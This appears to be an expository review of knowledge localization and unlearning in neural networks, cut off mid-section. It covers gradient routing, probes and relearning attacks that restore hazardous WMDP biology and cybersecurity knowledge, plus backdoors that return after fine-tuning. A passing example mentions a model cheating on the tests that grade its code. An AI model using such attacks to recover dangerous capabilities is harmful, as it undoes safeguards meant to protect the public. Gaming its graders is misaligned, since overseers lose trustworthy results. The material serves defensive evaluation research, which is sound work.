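# Verifying localization in neural networks by leakage measurement and relearning attacks

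## What it means for knowledge to reside in chosen parameters

In knowledge localization, developers try to confine one subject or behaviour, during training, to a part of a neural network that they have chosen in advance. If this works, they can delete that part and keep a model that lacks the subject or behaviour and does almost everything else as well as before. For example, a company might train a language model on general text and virology papers, steer what the model learns from the papers into one small block of its weights, and later delete the block. If the model then fails virology questions, it may have lost its knowledge of virology, or it may still hold that knowledge in a form that no longer reaches the output. Nobody can tell these two cases apart just by asking it questions.

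Most of the interest in localization comes from dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful ends. In the example from Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, virology helps one researcher make a vaccine but could help someone else design a deadly pathogen. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, but neither measure removes the knowledge from the weights, and a determined attacker may get past both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that a developer serve most users a version of the model with the sensitive part deleted and vetted users the full version.

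The question matters more when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can then modify the model however they like and that the developer cannot recall it. Making knowledge hard to reach offers little protection against people who can rewrite the weights. The same reasoning applies to habits. For example, a model may learn to program well and, in the same training, learn to cheat on the tests that grade its programs. A developer would like to delete the cheating without losing the programming ability.

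### Parameters, updates and deletion

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. A language model takes in text as numbers, passes them through the layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate results that the layers produce for each input, so they change with the text.

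The *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Training lowers the loss through *gradient updates*. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and an update moves all the parameters a small step the other way:

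$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. *Fine-tuning* continues the same procedure on an already trained model, usually with a smaller and narrower dataset.

In ordinary training, every example updates every parameter. Training on a virology paper therefore makes small changes throughout the network, and there is no reason to expect a single block to contain all the knowledge of virology. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that limits this spread by letting each example update only the parameters assigned to its kind of data.

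Work of this sort uses a *forget set*, which represents what the developers want to remove, and a *retain set*, which represents what they want to keep. The model's losses on held-out examples of each are the *forget loss* and the *retain loss*. After a successful deletion, the forget loss is high and the retain loss has hardly changed. The *designated parameters* are chosen beforehand to hold the forget material, and they can be a small share of the network. For one model in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designated one of the 32 attention heads (which carry information between positions in the text) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block of layers. All other parameters are the *remaining parameters*. *Ablation* means deleting the designated parameters or setting them to zero.

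*Post-hoc unlearning* needs no such preparation. It changes a model that has already learned the forget material until the model performs badly on the forget set. One method minimizes $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the retain set low. Another, called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the activations for forget text towards a random direction. Both methods are designed to make the model fail on the forget set, but neither objective requires removing the knowledge from the weights.

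### Two claims in one

Knowledge resides in the designated parameters if the model needs them for a capability and the remaining parameters do not contain that capability. The first condition concerns how the model behaves once the designated parameters are ablated. The second concerns everything that someone could recover from the remaining parameters with further work, and it is the condition that matters to a developer worried about attackers.

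The first claim can be true of a network even when the second is false. Suppose a made-up network answers a question about the melting point of some compound, and gives the right answer whenever the evidence for it adds up to at least 1. Training has stored the fact twice. The designated parameters contribute 0.6 and the remaining parameters contribute another 0.6, so the intact network reaches 1.2. Ablating the designated parameters leaves 0.6, and the network now fails every time, so the first claim is true. The second is false because a complete copy of the fact survives in the remaining parameters. An update that multiplies their contribution by 1.7 restores the correct answer.

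Suppose the remaining layers compute a melting point by themselves, and the designated parameters only pass the result to the last layer in a form it can use. After ablation, the last layer receives scrambled numbers and outputs nonsense. The forget loss is very high, but all the chemical knowledge is still in the remaining layers, and a small repair would make it usable again.

So the ablation test can refute localization but cannot establish it. Localization has failed if the ablated model still answers well, but the second claim remains open if it answers badly.

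*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's outputs alone cannot show whether it has forgotten something. For any model that seems from its outputs to have forgotten, one can build a second model that gives the same outputs on every input but whose hidden layer also carries all the features of the original model, connected to the output by weights of zero. The two models therefore get the same score on any measure computed from outputs, including accuracy, distance from a retrained model's outputs, and attacks that query the model to guess what was in its training data. In the simplest real case, someone deletes an image classifier's output unit for one class, which reduces accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves a related theorem, that a model can match a retrained model's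 outputs perfectly and still have different internal representations.

These existence proofs don't show how often real methods behave this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried 14 methods of making a small classifier forget the handwritten digit 3. Almost all of them reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, so the usual score could not rank them. Measurements of the hidden layers did distinguish them, and every approximate method differed on at least one measurement from models retrained without the digit.

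Researchers use *suppression* for the failure in which knowledge stays in the weights but the model has trouble expressing it, and *removal* for the case in which nothing is left to recover. Cloud and colleagues make the same distinction when they define robust unlearning as producing models that lack the internal mechanisms for a task, "as opposed to merely performing poorly" on it. In practice the difference is probably one of degree, since a method can remove most of the knowledge of a subject and leave some behind.

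### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run is *performance after ablation*, which means deleting the designated parameters and measuring the forget loss and the retain loss. The retain loss matters as much as the forget loss, because wrecking the whole network also produces a high forget loss. The forget loss can also mislead when ablation drives the probabilities of the relevant tokens to almost zero, which raises the loss sharply for reasons that have little to do with lost knowledge. Shilov and colleagues guard against this by fitting a simple correction to the output scores before measuring the loss.

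A *probe* is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read information from the activations of the remaining network. If a probe can recover the forgotten class from a hidden layer, that layer still separates the class from the others, regardless of the network's output.

*Leakage* is target knowledge that ends up outside the chosen parameters despite the training method. Researchers can estimate it by training ordinary models on known amounts of forget data and finding the one whose forget loss matches that of the ablated model. The estimate is the number of forget-data tokens that the matching model was trained on.

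A *relearning attack* fine-tunes the model after the deletion and measures how much of the target comes back and how quickly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) runs the attack at several learning rates and reports the strongest recovery, since a real attacker would also try more than one setting. Of the four tests, this one is closest to what people would do with downloaded weights.

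### Why every test needs a comparison

The number each of these tests produces means little until one knows what it would be if the knowledge were absent. Results in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) show that it can be above zero even then. The researchers used several methods to make a classifier forget one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They also trained a new classifier without that class. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class, first at the output and then for a linear probe on the last hidden layer.

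| Model | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.00% | 77.35% |
| Unlearned by training on random labels | 0.00% | 92.49% |
| Unlearned by pushing outputs away from the original's (SCRUB) | 0.00% | 74.79% |
| Unlearned by projecting out the class's directions (SVD) | 0.00% | 61.80% |

A probe could pick out the missing class 77% of the time in the retrained classifier, which had never seen a picture of it, because features that a network learns for other objects are good enough to distinguish a new one. Every method in the table fails against a standard of zero. The random-label method scores 15 points above the retrained classifier, which is good evidence that it only suppressed the class. SCRUB scores close to the retrained classifier, and the projection method scores well below it. Scoring below is also a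 failure, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call over-unlearning. The method has erased more than retraining would, and an observer can detect that too.

The usual standard for absence is a *filtered reference model*, a comparable model trained without the target data. Lee and colleagues call theirs an oracle. Relearning attacks especially need this comparison because any capable model can learn a subject from scratch. A model that has never seen a virology paper will learn virology when fine-tuned on virology papers. Roland and colleagues therefore expect even filtered models to recover partially once the attacker has enough data. Recovery is evidence of leftover knowledge only when it is faster or larger than the reference model's. If the reference model needs 300 steps to reach a given forget loss and the ablated model needs 40, the ablated model had a head start, probably from knowledge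 in its remaining parameters. If the ablated model needs 290 steps, the attack has found almost no leftover knowledge.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates this head start quite well. They trained a language model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. As a control, they trained a randomly initialised network to copy the same outputs. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, while the control learned it at about the oracle's pace. The two copies had the same outputs but started from different weights, so leftover Korean is the obvious explanation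 for the gap. The experiment showed the same pattern when the material to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a more extreme case with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants by tampering with some of the training pictures. Editing a single layer of an image classifier, either the last layer or a middle one, cut the success rates of three such attacks to between 1.5% and 7.8%. After the last-layer edit, one training step on 120 clean pictures and 8 tampered ones brought the rates back to 97%, 100% and 76%. A clean model given the same step stayed at 1–2%, so the step alone was not enough to teach the trigger.

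The standard is demanding, at least for some subjects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data withstood fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. But a reference model is only as good as its filter. In the backdoor study, the defender knew of just 10% of the tampered pictures. After retraining without those, the attacks still succeeded 76–100% of the time, because the model learned the trigger from the other 90%. Chance also affects the reference model's score. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the probe scored 85.2% on the retrained model and 75.0% on the original, which had seen the class. Every unlearning method they tried scored below the retrained model, so by that standard none of them left a trace. I read this as noise in the reference score, and a reason to train several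 reference models with different random seeds, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure of what a model's weights contain, because other factors can affect it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) concludes that a measure of the information in a model at release cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. Changing the fine-tuning data can make recovery clearer evidence of what the weights contain. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes attacks that use harmless data separate from the forget set. Ideally, a model retrained without the target knowledge recovers none of it under such an attack, because the attack data doesn't supply it either. Anything the unlearned model recovers must then have already been in its weights.

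## Unlearned facts that return after training on other facts

A relearning attack needs a filtered reference model for comparison, but most large language models have none, because making one would mean repeating pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) without the forget data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the need for one by fine-tuning the model on some of the facts a developer tried to remove. They then test it on other facts from the same collection, which can't be inferred from the first set.

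### The held-out-facts test

Their definition of removal compares two possible worlds. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained the same model in that world and then unlearned the date. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights should come out the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, with $Y$ for the right answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, removal means

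$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one quantity helps to predict another.

Nobody can compute this for a real network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They start with independent facts, meaning that knowing all but one of them doesn't help someone guess the last. They split the facts at random into a part $T$ for the attacker and a held-out part $V$, and unlearn both. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$, and the score is the model's accuracy on $V$.

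One of the collections contains the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the game *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. Training on the king's date gives no information about the game's. If the model cannot date *Pac-Man* after unlearning but can after training on the king's date, the game's date was probably in its weights all along. A single right answer could be luck, but each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% over many questions, and a score well above that must come from the weights. The guessing rate therefore serves as the baseline, which in an ordinary relearning attack comes from a reference model. The attacker can also train on hundreds of facts without teaching the ones being tested.

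The argument fails if the facts help to predict each other. To test whether they do, the researchers took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its accuracy on $V$ was at most 31.2%. They estimated the sampling error at up to 5.5 points and reported the best result over several settings, so a score slightly above 25% is about what chance would produce. They could not run the same test on real facts, because all their models already knew many of those facts.

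They used four collections:

- *Years* contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- *MMLU*, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, supplied ten groups of subjects with little overlap. The attacker trained on four groups, a fifth was held out, and the other five served as the retain set.
- *WMDP-Deduped* comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The researchers cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 by discarding any that resembled each other or tested a skill.
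- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random years of birth. The researchers had to teach these to the model by fine-tuning before they could unlearn them.

Each collection had five parts of 157 questions each. The attacker could use four, and the fifth was held out. The main model was Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters and open weights released by Meta. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the scoring, because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of phrasing it.

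### What came back

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on random incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which is the method that raises the forget loss while keeping the retain loss low. They kept only the settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its retain accuracy, and they measured success by a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

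The original model gets the same training because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise its score too. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

A recovery rate of 88% means that slightly less than 88% of the knowledge returned, because a model can score 25% by guessing. If the original model scores 70% after training on $T$, for example, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%. That is 36.6 of the 45 points above guessing, or 81%. Even with this correction, most of what the methods seemed to have removed was still there.

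In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the newer Llama 3.1 8B and published the accuracies at each stage. They measure accuracy as the average probability, in percent, that the model gives to the right option. Gradient ascent in this table includes a loss on retain data, so it is close to gradient difference.

| Facts | Method | Original | After unlearning | After training on $T$ |
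| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years | Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 46.1 | 64.0 |
| Years | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Gradient ascent | 57.6 | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| WMDP biology | Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| WMDP biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |

In the cybersecurity rows, unlearning lowered accuracy almost to the guessing rate, and the attack restored nearly all of the loss. For gradient ascent on biology, the final score was 5 points above the original, probably because of the practice effect that the recovery rate corrects for. RMU on biology showed less recovery than the others, but the biology set has only 144 questions, about 29 of them held out. RMU has not become much harder to reverse since then. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest attack restored 27 points of accuracy to a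 Llama 3.1 8B model treated with RMU.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed only because they also had to protect the model's other knowledge. They weakened that protection, applying RMU to *Years* so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the dates.

### Planted facts are easier to remove

For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, and random guessing would give at least 25%. The rate stayed high after RMU.

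This could mean that the birthdays were gone, or that the attack does not work on birthdays. Another of their experiments makes the second explanation less likely. They taught a model birthdays while updating only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they unlearned some of those birthdays while updating only the second half, which left the layers that had learned them unchanged. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on the retain set. Training on $T$ brought the forget set back to 83%, so the attack can recover birthdays when they are present.

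So two of the three methods probably removed most of the planted facts but failed on facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Planted facts are convenient for testing because the experimenter knows exactly which models have seen them, but a method that passes such a test may still leave pretrained knowledge in place. The evidence comes from one dataset, though, and the result was sensitive to a small mistake. An early version of *Random Birthdays* accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and the attack recovered the facts in that version.

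### Why the removal is shallow

The unlearning objectives explain much of this. Gradient difference scores the model only on its outputs. Erasing a model's answers to several hundred questions about computer security would take several hundred separate changes, one for each association. But the model produces all of those answers through the same steps: recognising the kind of question, retrieving something relevant and turning it into an answer. A small change to those steps can spoil every answer at once.

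Gradient descent is likely to find the shared change first, because updates that point the same way across many examples add up, while changes that matter to only one fact largely average out. Once the outputs are bad, erasing the facts as well doesn't improve the objective. Fine-tuning on $T$ then repairs the shared route, which the facts in $V$ also use. RMU targets activations rather than outputs, but it can also meet its objective by disturbing them in the same way for all forget text.

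Xiao and colleagues found a version of this in the activations. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on forget text and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along those directions, and the attack reversed the movement there, often by more than 90%, while reversing much less of it along the minor directions. A simplified analysis, which treats the network as linear near its starting weights, gives the share recovered along direction $k$ as

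$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $t$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. When an attack has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Ordinary unlearning therefore makes most of its changes along high-variance directions, where an attacker can reverse them fastest.

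The researchers also built a method, minor component unlearning (MCU), that leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. Leaving out the 32 most dominant directions held cybersecurity accuracy after the attack to 31.6%, compared with 36.9% for 32 middling directions and 37.6% for 32 random ones. The choice of directions has a moderate effect.

Prompts alone can also recover unlearned facts. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) deleted words from a question one at a time and measured how much each deletion lowered the probability of the model's answer. Before unlearning, a model correctly answered that nurses in Scotland accepted a 6.5% pay rise in 2023, relying on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it relied on other words and answered 7%. Across six unlearning methods, the models kept focusing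 on the original key words in 70% of the news questions they still answered correctly, and in 35% of those they now got wrong. Adding an instruction to focus on the key words brought back many of the lost answers without changing any weights, so the unlearned models still contained those answers.

Retraining a neural network on some of its damaged memories can restore others, an effect known long before language models. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small network 100 random associations, damaged them by teaching it 5 new ones, and then retrained it on some of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the other associations improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when only 10 of the 100 were retrained. This happened because each association was spread over many weights, and the retraining pushed all of those weights back towards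 their old values.

### What kind of training data brings knowledge back

If unlearning mostly blocks a shared route, then training on any data that uses the same route should reopen it, whatever the topic. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, seemed to contradict this, because text closer in topic to the forgotten material restored more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces much of that result to unequal training. BLUR trained the model for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets produced more updates. When the researchers equalised the number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text, did about as well as related text.

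The main experiment separates the effect of topic from that of sentence form. It uses TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model learned the whole dataset, then unlearned ten of the authors. The target facts were those ten authors' full names. One relearning set contained questions about the same authors, such as where one was born, but none about their names. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the target questions. The table gives the share of forgotten names that came back.

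| Training steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same form of question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

A model trained without the ten authors recovered no names from either set, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights. The percentages are based on only about ten names, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. This finding also qualifies the birthday result, because the names were planted facts that did return.

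The researchers then looked at which words the unlearning had suppressed. The answers in TOFU tend to repeat a stock opening, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on the opening far more than on the name. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name 90% of the time. The shared route was therefore the opening, which the model had lost while keeping the fact. The loss spread more evenly when the model unlearned questions that GPT-4o had paraphrased into many forms. After 50 steps of this unlearning, neither questions of the same form nor supplying the opening brought back any names. That is good evidence that this route no longer recovers the names, though other attacks might.

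Their results on pretrained knowledge also suggest that unlearned facts can return, but these results are harder to interpret. After a Llama 2 model had unlearned Harry Potter, training it on passages about him barely changed its score on ten test questions, even though the passages contained answers to five of them. Training it on questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes raised the score to its original level or above. But GPT-4o graded how well each completion answered the question, and the experiment had no control model without the knowledge, so some of the gain may have come from the model recovering its general ability to answer trivia questions. In a similar experiment on biochemistry, the most effective text replaced most of the technical terms with nonsense but still named the enzyme, so it had not entirely removed the topic.

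Unlearned facts can return after training on data that was not chosen for any connection to them. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, made two models unlearn biology and then fine-tuned them on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. RMU reduced a Llama 3 model's biology accuracy from 69.6% to 13.6%, and fine-tuning on the web pages restored it to 69.5%. A method based on gradient ascent gave similar results. They trained for 1,000 steps, but 100 were usually enough. A model that knew no biology but always picked an option would score about 25%, so the unlearned model, at 13.6%, was often failing to give a usable answer. General text may be enough to repair that failure.

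Training on unrelated text does not always restore unlearned knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on a small number of forget samples, or of samples related to them, fully restored the knowledge of models unlearned by methods like RMU, while training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not. The amount of training and the type of text may explain the difference from the 2024 result. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares attacks that use forget data, retain data, or both. Using both recovered the most forgotten content for every unlearning method, and some models that seemed robust to retain data alone returned most of that content once the attacker also had forget data. Surviving a weak attack is therefore poor evidence that knowledge was removed. The held-out-facts test is a fairly strong attack because it trains on $T$, which is real forget data in the same form as the questions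 in $V$.

### Comparing methods from equal starting points

Researchers often summarise an attack by the gap between accuracy before and after it, which can mislead when models start from different accuracies. Xiao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to *Years* with and without sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique meant to make unlearning harder to reverse. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 64.0% without the technique, a gap of 18 points, and from 25.8% to 63.7% with it, a gap of 38 points. Both models ended at almost the same accuracy and differed only in how far unlearning had lowered it beforehand, so the gap wrongly suggests that the technique made the model twice as fragile.

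When the researchers added MCU to a strong existing method, the same problem made MCU look better than it was. They therefore saved both models after every pass through the data, attacked each saved version, and compared versions with almost the same forget accuracy and similar damage to general text prediction.

| Comparison | Method | Before the attack | After the attack | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
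| Cybersecurity, unmatched | Existing method | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| Cybersecurity, unmatched | With MCU added | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| Cybersecurity, matched | Existing method | 23.6 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| Cybersecurity, matched | With MCU added | 23.9 | 32.6 | 8.7 |
| Biology, matched | Existing method | 23.2 | 29.6 | 6.5 |
| Biology, matched | With MCU added | 22.8 | 25.4 | 2.5 |

The existing method's gap is three times as large as MCU's in the unmatched comparison, but less than twice as large when both methods start from equal points. MCU still helps, but about half of its apparent advantage on cybersecurity came from starting higher. The biology difference is only about 4 points on a very small set of questions.

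After the attack, the biology model with MCU scores 25.4%, which is the guessing rate, but the held-out-facts test cannot show that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hides every fact in a different place, training on $T$ may not uncover $V$ even if $V$ is still in the weights. MCU may well do something like this, because it pushes unlearning into directions that differ between examples. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attacker who copies the original model's activations, and the scores stayed below 29%, but that attacker still had only $T$. Fine-tuning on $V$ itself and comparing the result with a reference model that never learned the facts would test this case better.

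### What distillation changes

Lee and colleagues found that their bilingual model kept its Korean even when its outputs matched an English-only model's, so they tried keeping the outputs and discarding the weights. They first unlearned the target with a standard method, either gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt (which pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens). They then distilled the unlearned model by training a randomly initialised network of the same design to copy its output probabilities. Because the new network learns only from those outputs, it cannot acquire Korean that remains in the old weights without affecting the outputs.

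The distilled models relearned Korean, and multiplication and division, much more slowly than models that had only been unlearned. In some cases they relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the unlearning worked, because the new network also copies whatever unlearning failed to suppress. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation gave a less robust model after RMU than after MaxEnt. RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which the model should keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it should forget. MaxEnt left 80% and 1.3%, respectively.

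Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

In this formula $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights stay as they are, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ noise replaces them entirely. Damaging the weights more made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the wanted abilities. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

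Those figures come from small models that the researchers trained for the purpose. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the method also slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. But it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers attribute these results to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They expect developers with more computing power to do better, but did not test this.

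## The first gradient routing tests on digits, stories and virology

Post-hoc unlearning is applied after a network has spread its knowledge widely, and it tends to block a shared route to that knowledge. Gradient routing is applied during training and controls which parameters learn from which data. Cloud and colleagues posted their paper on the method on 6 October 2024 and revised it on 29 November. They tried it on handwritten digits, children's stories and virology, and each time they needed a way to test what the rest of the network still contained. Later studies of localization use larger versions of the same tests.

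### Masking the backward pass

A training step has two passes. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into a prediction, and the loss scores that prediction. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the loss to find how much each activation and each parameter contributed to it. For an activation $v$, it adds up the effects that $v$ has on the loss through every later quantity $u$ that uses it. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a weight $\alpha$, which depends on the training example $z_i$:

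$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

The tildes mark derivatives that the weights $\alpha$ have altered. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If $\alpha$ is 0 for some connection, the example can't change anything behind that connection, at least not by that path. The forward pass is unchanged, so the whole network still takes part in every prediction.

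Cloud and colleagues mask only a few layers and give the same mask to a whole group of data, such as everything in the forget set. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, this takes one line:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the output of a layer, and `detach()` returns the same values but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to the original activation, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. It only multiplies the gradient that passes back through the activation. A mask of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a mask of 0 stops it. A mask of −0.75 turns a gradient of 0.4 into −0.3, which moves the parameters that produce that activation in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

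The line shields only the parameters that compute a masked activation. Parameters in the next layer that take this activation as input can still learn from forget data, and layers without a mask learn from every example. Some forget data therefore influences the remaining parameters even if every label is correct, which is one reason to test the result.

For language models, the researchers used a procedure called *Expand, Route, Ablate* (ERA). They add new neurons to some of the layers and train the whole model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget set, they reduce or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, while the new neurons learn normally. Tokens in the retain set update both old and new neurons. Finally, they delete the new neurons and fine-tune briefly on retain data, because the rest of the network was trained with those neurons in place.

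### The certificate decoder

The digit experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. This one compressed each 28-by-28-pixel image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into 32 numbers. The researchers routed digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the bottom 16. They also added penalties to the loss for large numbers in the code and for correlations between its two halves.

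To test whether the split had worked, they trained a new decoder, which they call a *certificate*, to reconstruct all ten digits from one half of the code, without changing the code itself. If the certificate could not reconstruct 0–4 from the bottom half, that would suggest that half contained little information about them.

The table gives the bottom-half certificate's average absolute error per pixel for several ways of training the autoencoder. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

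| Autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trained on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Trained on 5–9 only, with a weaker size penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The first row shows the main result. From the bottom half, the certificate reconstructed 5–9 well but produced almost the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. In the second row, without the penalties, the error on 0–4 was just as high, but the certificate could not reconstruct 5–9 either. The two halves had therefore not specialised, which the 0–4 column alone would not reveal.

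The fifth row is the most important control. This autoencoder had never seen a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, yet a certificate could reconstruct those digits from its code as accurately as the digits it had seen. Handwritten digits share strokes and curves, so a code that describes an 8 well can also describe a 3. Similarly, the classifier in Gao and colleagues' experiments could distinguish a class it had never seen. A certificate's success therefore doesn't show that the missing digits were used to train the code.

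The control, trained only on 5–9, had an error of 0.08 on 0–4, so the error of 0.32 in the first row is well above what leaving out the data would produce. Much of the difference comes from the size penalty, which discourages the code from carrying features that its own digits don't need. With a weaker version of the penalty, the control's error on 0–4 was 0.27. When the penalties were kept but all ten digits could train the whole code, the error on 0–4 was only 0.13, so the split needed both routing and the penalties.

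In another variant, the researchers trained the bottom half on all ten digits and penalised large values there more heavily. The certificate's error was 0.23 on 0–4 and 0.13 on 5–9, so a certificate can do poorly even on digits used to train the half it reads.

The test examines the code and provides little evidence about the encoder that produces it. The mask acts only at the encoder's output, so the earlier layers learn from all ten digits. Their parameters probably still contain the information needed to describe a 3, even if the bottom half of the code does not. Fine-tuning the encoder might quickly restore the missing digits, but the experiment did not test this.

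Cloud and colleagues report that the error on the routed-away digits stayed higher over a wide range of settings, but that the difference between the reconstructions was less striking outside the settings they chose. They obtained a similar split in a classifier for CIFAR-100 pictures, but its accuracy dropped significantly.

### What a probe can show

The certificate is a probe with an image as its output, and researchers who study language models have argued for years about what probes can show. A failed probe establishes that one kind of model, trained in one way, did not extract the information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this as an inequality. Let $T$ be the property of interest and $R$ the activations. Then

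$$I(T;R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

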